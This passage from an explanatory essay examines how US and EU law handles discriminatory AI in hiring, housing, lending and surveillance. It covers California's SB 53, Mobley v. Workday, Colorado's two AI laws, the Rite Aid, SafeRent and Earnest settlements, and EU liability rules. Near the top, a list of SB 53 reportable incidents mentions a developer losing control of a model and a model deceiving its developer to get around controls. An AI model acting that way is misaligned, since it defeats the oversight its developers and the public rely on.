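Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Less than a year later, it sued Colorado over a law that would have required it to prevent discrimination. These actions are consistent under the narrow view, though a company also has a commercial reason to prefer duties it finds easier to meet.

### When an American developer must report an incident

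US states that regulate frontier models use much narrower definitions than the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It recognises four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
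- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A model that rejects women or Black applicants fits none of these descriptions. The health algorithm would not have qualified either, even if someone had shown that it led to the deaths of more than 50 Black patients. The law treats mass death as a catastrophic risk only if it could result from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a model did escape and injure people, the developer would have to report the injuries whether or not they followed a racial pattern.

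New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators later amended it to follow California's approach more closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Under laws like these, developers could mention discrimination in a report about some other disaster, but discrimination alone could hardly be the reason for filing one.

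Supporters of the narrow view think a safety law should work this way, as long as another law deals with discrimination. In the United States, that is mostly civil-rights law, which Congress wrote long before employers used AI to screen applicants.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of that law is a case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, that he was qualified for all of them, and that he got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

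Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal statutes cover employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out her reasoning:

1. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. A company becomes an agent when an employer hands over a traditional function of employers, such as rejecting applicants.
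3. Mobley alleges that Workday's customers handed over that function.
4. It makes no difference whether the agent carries out the function with people or with software.
5. So, if the allegations are true, Workday can be liable.

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have no discriminatory intent, and on Workday's reading the vendor wouldn't be covered. Apparently, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She thought that distinguishing software from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

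The ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then removes everybody over 40, the spreadsheet's maker hasn't made that decision. The depot tool's supplier would be in a weaker position, since its product selected which applicants reached the interview stage.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but the appeals court for the region has held that awareness alone is not enough to show intent. The disparate-impact claims went ahead.

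The decision assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and made no finding of discrimination. His 100 rejections suggest discrimination, but how strongly depends on how often qualified applicants normally pass each screening, which perhaps nobody outside Workday knows. If they have a 20% chance each time, 100 independent rejections would happen by luck less than once in a billion times. If they have a 3% chance, it would happen about 5% of the time. Even a very unlikely run of rejections would not show whether the cause was race, age, disability or something else on his CV.

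### The later rulings

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she considered the critical issue to be whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on that group, a question the same evidence could settle for all of them. In December 2025 the court approved a plan for notifying these applicants (Charap and Houri 2023, case summary since updated).

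Workday then argued that the federal law against age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The ruling closest to the depot tool's case came on June 22, 2026, when Judge Lin let Jill Hughes, another applicant who has joined the suit, proceed with a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring software can use "proxy indicators" of illness to screen people out. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. A gap that the depot tool treats as a sign of a poor manager may reflect years of caring for children, or months of treatment for cancer, so the same rule could burden women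 and disabled people for different reasons.

The ruling also let the applicants sue under California's discrimination law, although they live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday's liability under that law would be direct, meaning it would answer for its own conduct whether or not its customers were liable for theirs. Judge Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, so she didn't decide whether there was any such bias.

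Workday denies the allegations. It says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that it doesn't make hiring decisions, and that it tests its products rigorously under its "Responsible AI program". But in June 2026, Law360 reported, a judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected them. The evidence that might show whether the tools discriminate therefore exists, and the people who have to prove it can't see it. (A court would not normally let Workday rely on the same data in its defence while keeping them secret.)

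Under the AI Act, by contrast, a supplier must put test results in a technical file that authorities outside the company can inspect, although an applicant would not automatically see the file either.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's surviving federal claims all depend on disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, a few weeks before the ruling on the age claim, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using that theory to enforce civil-rights law. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, the order's rationale was that the theory forces employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. New York and New Jersey have since moved in the opposite direction.

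The order could not repeal disparate impact law, because Congress wrote it into the main employment statute in 1991. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told its clients that the age ruling was important partly for this reason. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency for workplace discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley's case, but applicants can no longer expect such help.

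This matters more for software than for most employment practices. A rejected applicant seldom knows that an employer used AI, let alone how the tool treated other applicants. Claims Journal reports that experts attribute the small number of lawsuits partly to this and to the complexity of such cases. A federal agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved anything, but an applicant without an agency's help first has to find a lawyer and get through several rounds of motions. Mobley sued in 2023 and still doesn't have a trial verdict.

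### Colorado's first law

Colorado came closer than any other US state to regulating discriminatory AI the way governments regulate unsafe products. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems, which make or influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. An early version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), required developers to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Courts would presume that a developer had done so if it followed the bill's specific requirements. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the final law also required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general.

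This law would have applied the safety model to discrimination, imposing duties before any harm occurred and requiring no proof of intent, but it never took effect. State officials worried that it would hold back innovation, and legislators delayed it until June 30, 2026. In April 2026, xAI sued to block it, arguing in part that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reports.

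The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the government argued that liability based on "statistics alone" would push companies to design their systems around race and sex. One official said that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results".

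That last claim can be true of a law that requires equal selection rates for groups that differ in qualifications. But a depot tool that stopped penalising irrelevant gaps would assess managers better, and a duty of reasonable care would not have required equal results in every case. The exemption for diversity was a more serious problem for the state, because it allowed deliberate discrimination of a kind US courts increasingly reject.

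### Colorado's second law

The court never had to decide, because in May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly repealed the law and replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Instead it gives people information and a chance to object.

Under the new law, the depot company would have to tell applicants in Colorado that it uses a hiring assistant. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to explain in plain language what part the assistant played and how she could exercise her rights. She could correct factual errors and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software.

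These rules would give applicants the assistant rejects a way to appeal. They would do less about the penalty for gaps, because a woman who really spent five years at home has no error to correct, and the law doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions. The reviewer might overrule the assistant in her case, but the next woman would have to ask for her own review.

California's new rules on automated decisions start the same day and cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist a decision, if they materially influence it. The depot company's assistant would probably count in both states, because its recruiters don't read the CVs it rejects. California generally requires an opt-out or a human appeal, but it exempts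 some hiring tools that both work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer therefore couldn't use the exemption for a tool that is accurate but unlawfully discriminates.

Colorado's new law still leaves companies liable under the state's older discrimination statutes. When a developer and its customer are both involved, a court must divide the fault between them. Neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other, so the depot tool's supplier couldn't sell a discriminatory product and make the company promise to pay any damages. However, a developer is not liable if the customer used the product in a way the developer had not intended or advertised.

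Enforcement of the new duties will probably be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. The legislature budgeted for the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee in the first year.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes how the office is writing detailed rules, which it must finish before January. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and that businesses need a proper grace period. Rejected applicants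 could also object to it, since most discriminatory software is neither egregious nor intentional.

### Whether "malfunction" lets organisations blame the machine

Critics of the malfunction view worry that a company will blame the computer to avoid responsibility. Courts have not been receptive to this defence. In a 2024 Canadian case, an airline's chatbot had given a bereaved customer wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible. Under Colorado's new law, using automated technology does not excuse a company from any legal obligation, including those under discrimination law.

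Workday says that its software works properly and that its customers make the decisions. An employer who is sued may well reply that it relied on a reputable supplier. This seems a greater danger to applicants than companies calling discrimination a "malfunction", because each company can blame the other while both insist that the software works. Judge Lin's ruling and Colorado's rules on dividing fault make it harder for companies to avoid responsibility this way.

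The critics are right about disparate treatment law, where a claimant has to prove intent and a company that describes the result as an unforeseen fault is denying intent. Even a company that knew about the fault and left it alone may be protected, because awareness of a bad effect is not enough to prove intent. Under safety regulation, a maker that knew about a dangerous fault and did nothing would be in the worst possible position. As federal agencies abandon disparate impact, more American enforcement depends on intent, and the excuse becomes more useful. But a company can also deny intent without calling the result a malfunction, by saying that it never meant any harm.

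### Whether "ethics" makes compliance optional

Calling discriminatory AI behaviour an ethical problem does not change the law that a court applies, although the opposite worry is that managers who hear the word "ethics" will assume they may do as they like. Workday uses the language of ethics when it describes its bias testing as part of a "Responsible AI program", but Judge Lin has applied the same statutes that she would apply to a company with no such programme.

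The worry is more realistic where no law requires a company to act. When Colorado dropped its duty of care, discrimination remained illegal, but the annual impact assessments that might prevent it became voluntary again. Voluntary commitments needn't be empty. Developers who follow the general-purpose code, for example, gain a recognised way to satisfy a binding law. But a company's own ethics code usually has no such law behind it, and the company can skip its annual bias test without telling anyone.

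## What remedies follow for people and for systems

Suppose a court holds the depot company responsible for how its original screening tool treated women who applied. The court can order the company to change the tool, give the women redress, or both. Changing the tool may protect future applicants but still leave these women without an interview, while a payment may help them but leave future applicants unprotected.

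| Remedy | Aimed at | For a woman the tool has already rejected | For the next applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or retraining | The system | Nothing, unless the company also reconsiders her | A fairer score, if the patch works |
| Withdrawal, recall or ban | The system | Nothing | A decision by some other method, which may be no fairer |
| Deletion of the model | The system | Nothing | Some protection against the tool's quiet return |
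| Fresh decision | People | A second chance, if a job is still open | Nothing |
| Explanation | People | A reason, and perhaps grounds for a challenge | Nothing directly |
| Compensation | People | Money | Nothing, unless the cost persuades the company to change |
| Apology | People | An admission that she was right to complain | Very little |
| Change to the institution | People, and often the system too | Some assurance if she applies again | Fairer managers as well as fairer software |

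People who regard discrimination as a malfunction tend to ask for fixes to the system, since engineers know how to supply those. The face-analysis companies released better software, and Obermeyer's team helped the maker of the health algorithm choose a better prediction target. Both repairs were worth making, but neither gave anything to the people the earlier versions had failed. People who regard discrimination as an injustice start from what somebody owes the person wronged, so they are more likely to ask for compensation, an apology or a different institution.

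### What a patch does for someone already refused

If the supplier removes the penalty for gaps in employment, the corrected tool may pass men and women at the same rate. But this doesn't help the 140 women the old version rejected. They probably won't hear about the change, because suppliers don't usually tell rejected applicants about software updates.

Software does make it much easier to redo a biased selection, though. A manager can't judge 400 applications again as if he had never held anything against career breaks, but the supplier can run the same 400 files through the corrected tool in minutes. The company could then invite the women who pass. If it has already filled the jobs, it could put them first in line for the next vacancy, which US courts sometimes order. Courts are reluctant to remove the people who got the jobs, since those people did nothing wrong.

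Rerunning the files would also help some men. A man who spent two years nursing his father also has a gap, and the old tool marked him down for it. He probably has no claim for sex discrimination, because the rule did not burden men as a group. On the malfunction view, he is as much a victim of the error as the women are, which counts in that view's favour.

A recall normally helps a product's owners, even when the fault has affected other people. When Volkswagen bought back its diesel cars, it paid the drivers. It did not pay the people who had breathed the extra exhaust, although it separately put more than $2 billion into a fund for reducing pollution. The depot company owns the depot tool, so a recall with a refund would compensate the company rather than the women it rejected.

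### Rite Aid: a ban and a deletion

One of the best-known American orders against a discriminatory AI system dealt almost entirely with the system. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The system relied on tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and produced thousands of false matches. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones.

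Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. In one example from FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, reported by The Record, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work to comfort her. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, it said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and ended the pilot more than three years earlier.

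The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms. Rite Aid had to:

- stop using face recognition in its shops and online for five years
- delete its customers' photos and videos within 45 days, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and swear that it had done so
- tell other companies that had received this material to delete it too
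- test any other automated biometric surveillance before using it and every year afterwards, in realistic conditions, and measure whether errors varied with race, sex, age or disability
- switch such a system off if it could not promptly remove the risk of substantial injury, discrimination or severe distress

The duty to delete models rests on the idea that a company that unfairly collected images of people's faces should not keep what it learned from them. The testing duties look much more like safety regulation. Under them, discrimination and physical injury are both reasons to switch a machine off, as defenders of the wide-safety view would want.

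The FTC's remedies included no payment to shoppers. The FTC had brought the case under a provision that, the Supreme Court held in 2021, doesn't let courts make a company repay consumers, and Rite Aid was bankrupt. So the girl and her mother would have had to bring their own claim under another law to seek compensation. The size of their loss made no difference to the FTC's order.

The ban also has less practical effect than it may seem. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology years before the ban, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, while the ban was still in force. The order is probably more useful as a warning to other retailers.

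### SafeRent and Earnest: money and changed practice

In the case against SafeRent, which sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant, some of the people who had lost out received money. Mary Louis and other renters in Massachusetts had housing vouchers, which pay landlords directly for more than 73% of the rent on average. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented them, the score ignored the vouchers but counted debts unrelated to renting, and landlords could not adjust it. The law firm argued that this use of credit history lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic renters in particular. In 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

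SafeRent replied, much as Workday did later, that landlords made the final decision. The judge still let the claims under housing law go ahead, and the parties settled for $2.275 million, with SafeRent admitting no wrongdoing. The *Final Approval Order* (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) covers voucher holders who failed to get a home because of their score after May 2021, or after May 2020 if they were Black or Hispanic. The court will supervise the settlement for five years.

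The settlement also requires a landlord who wants a score to certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). For five years, SafeRent will not score voucher holders or recommend whether to accept them, so landlords have to look at the applicants' records. If the company develops a new score for voucher holders, an outsider must validate it, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* explains.

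The terms exempted voucher holders from the old score but did not require SafeRent to repair it. The exemption was quick to make and easy to check. But a Black renter without a voucher may still get a score that depends on credit history, so the remedy is narrower than the complaint about race. Louis did not get the flat she had applied for, and ABC News reports that she ended up in one that cost $200 more.

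In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with the attorney general of Massachusetts, who alleged that its automated lending models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The models used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which, like the gaps in employment in the depot tool, can track race even when race is not an input. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The company agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, test its models for unfair effects, adopt written rules for its use of AI and report to the attorney general.

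Earnest's terms combine the two kinds of remedy better than Rite Aid's do, but the money goes to the state rather than to the applicants. A student who borrowed from another lender at a higher rate because Earnest had rejected her is no better off until somebody passes the money on to her.

### What compensation does for the next applicant

In American employment cases, the amount a worker can recover depends on whether the employer meant to discriminate. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a woman who proves intentional sex discrimination can recover damages for distress, and sometimes punitive damages. The cap on the two combined rises with the employer's size, from $50,000 to $300,000. If she proves only disparate impact, she may get lost pay or a job, but neither kind of damages. The depot company would therefore save money by convincing the court that the penalty for gaps was an unforeseen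 fault.

Lost pay is hard to calculate when an applicant has lost only an interview. Suppose the company interviewed 160 people and hired 16 of them at $70,000 a year. The women lost about 20 interviews, or about two jobs at that hiring rate, but nobody can say who would have got them. In cases like this, courts have sometimes added up the lost pay and divided it among everyone who might have been chosen. One year's pay for two jobs is $140,000, or $1,000 for each of the 140 rejected women.

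The next applicant benefits only if the company expects to pay often enough that the tool isn't worth using. If women discover the problem and win their case after one round of hiring in ten, the average cost is $14,000 a round. A company that saves more than this by using the tool could keep it, pay occasionally, and go on marking women down. The terms on conduct in the SafeRent and Earnest settlements therefore matter at least as much as the money.

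### The Product Liability Directive

In Europe, the legal label can determine whether a claimant gets any compensation. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person need not have bought the product, so the directive avoids the weakness of recalls.

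However, the right to compensation covers only three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless people use it exclusively for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes

EU legislators confirmed in the preamble that other types of damage, "such as pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination", should not by themselves make a manufacturer liable, but that people keep any right to compensation under other laws.

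A claim could therefore succeed if a driver's car hits a child because its detector is bad at finding children, or if a Black patient's health suffers because an algorithm leaves her without care she needs. In both cases the claim would be for the injury, and the inequality would matter only as evidence of what went wrong.

A woman whom the depot tool rejects has no such claim, even if engineers agree that the tool is defective. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she might be able to claim for the illness and the wages she lost while ill, but not for the wages the job would have paid. She would also have to convince a court that a hiring tool which discriminates is unsafe. So she would not get compensation just because the tool's behaviour was called a malfunction, or even a safety failure, unless she could also show one of the listed types of damage.

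The consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first sell or put into use after December 8, 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 law. Member states also have to write the new rules into national law. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that only three of the 27 had finished and twelve had draft legislation.

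Injured people get help with evidence that a rejected job applicant would badly need:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

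The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it can't win simply by keeping its test results to itself.

### The AI Liability Directive and what is left

In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar help for other people whom AI had harmed. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, in some conditions, presumed that the provider's fault caused the damage. The Commission's example of someone who would benefit was a victim of discrimination in recruitment that involved AI, which closely matches the case of the rejected women.

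The proposal never became law. One committee of the European Parliament called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October, as its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Her comparison fits injuries and property damage, which product liability law already covers. The depot tool causes neither, so the women need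 new rules.

Kokalari's reply is little help to rejected applicants either. Regulators can fine suppliers that break the AI Act, but the Act does not give applicants a right to damages. They still have claims under equality law, and under data-protection law if the company misused their personal data.

Under equality law, an applicant can also receive more than the value of the lost chance. In Germany, an applicant who suffers discrimination can claim money for the wrong itself, apart from any lost wages. If she would not have got the job anyway, the limit is three months' pay. For the depot job that limit would be $17,500, compared with $1,000 in the American calculation. The German rule fits the injustice view well, because it compensates her for how the employer treated her even if a fair process would also have turned her down, though it doesn't give her a right to the job.

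### The Dutch benefits scandal

A few of the women might be content with an interview and some money. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage than a new decision could repair. Switching off the risk model would have left the families with their debts. The harm also came from officials and judges, who for years read the law so strictly that a parent who made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

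In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government promised affected parents at least €30,000. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month, but his party won the election in March and he remained prime minister. The state cancelled debts that the families owed to public bodies and took over many of their private ones. Legislators softened the rule on repayment. The data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory way, so the money stayed within the state. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration.

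The families needed nearly all of these remedies. The payment helped only them, while the change in the law helped only parents who might apply for the benefit later. The acknowledgement mattered too, because officials had spent years treating these people as criminals. But no scheme could give back a lost home or marriage, and compensation on this scale was slow. Far more people applied than the government had expected, and officials were still assessing individual losses years later.

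The scandal is the best evidence for the injustice view's claim that repairing software is not enough. It is less useful as a model for ordinary cases, because few employers do this much damage and a parliament can't hold an inquiry into every hiring tool.

### What each view would order for the depot tool

The depot case is small enough for one court to deal with all of it. People who hold the four views would give the court different advice:

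| View | For the tool | For the women |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Retrain it to predict how well people run depots, remove the penalty for irrelevant gaps, and test it again | Run their applications through the corrected tool, along with the men's |
| Wide safety | Suspend it while somebody examines the whole hiring process, and warn other employers that use it | Find everyone affected and reduce the damage, for example with fresh decisions |
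| Narrow safety | No order from a safety regulator, since nobody was injured; a court or equality body decides | Whatever discrimination law provides, such as lost pay or first place in line for a vacancy |
| Injustice | Ask whether the company should use it at all, and change how the managers hire | Compensation, an admission of the wrong, and a say in the new hiring rules |

Most of these orders are compatible, and a sensible court would combine several. The malfunction view gives the best instructions for correcting the tool, because someone has to specify what a corrected version should predict. The remedy it recommends for the women is also cheap and useful, but covers only the losses the error caused them. It gives the company no reason to apologise, or to pay a woman whom the corrected tool would also have rejected.

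Suspending the tool would probably return the decisions to the managers it learned from, so the next woman with a career gap may do no better unless the court also deals with the managers. A defender of the wide-safety view can accept this, since the managers are part of the system she wants to examine, but a regulator with power only over products could do little about them.

Deleting the model can also make it harder to help the people it rejected. The women may need the old version to prove what it did, and somebody may need to compare its scores with the corrected tool's to find out who missed an interview. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy its models, unless another law required it to keep them. The depot court should have an independent expert keep a copy until the women have received their new decisions and their money, and order the deletion after that.
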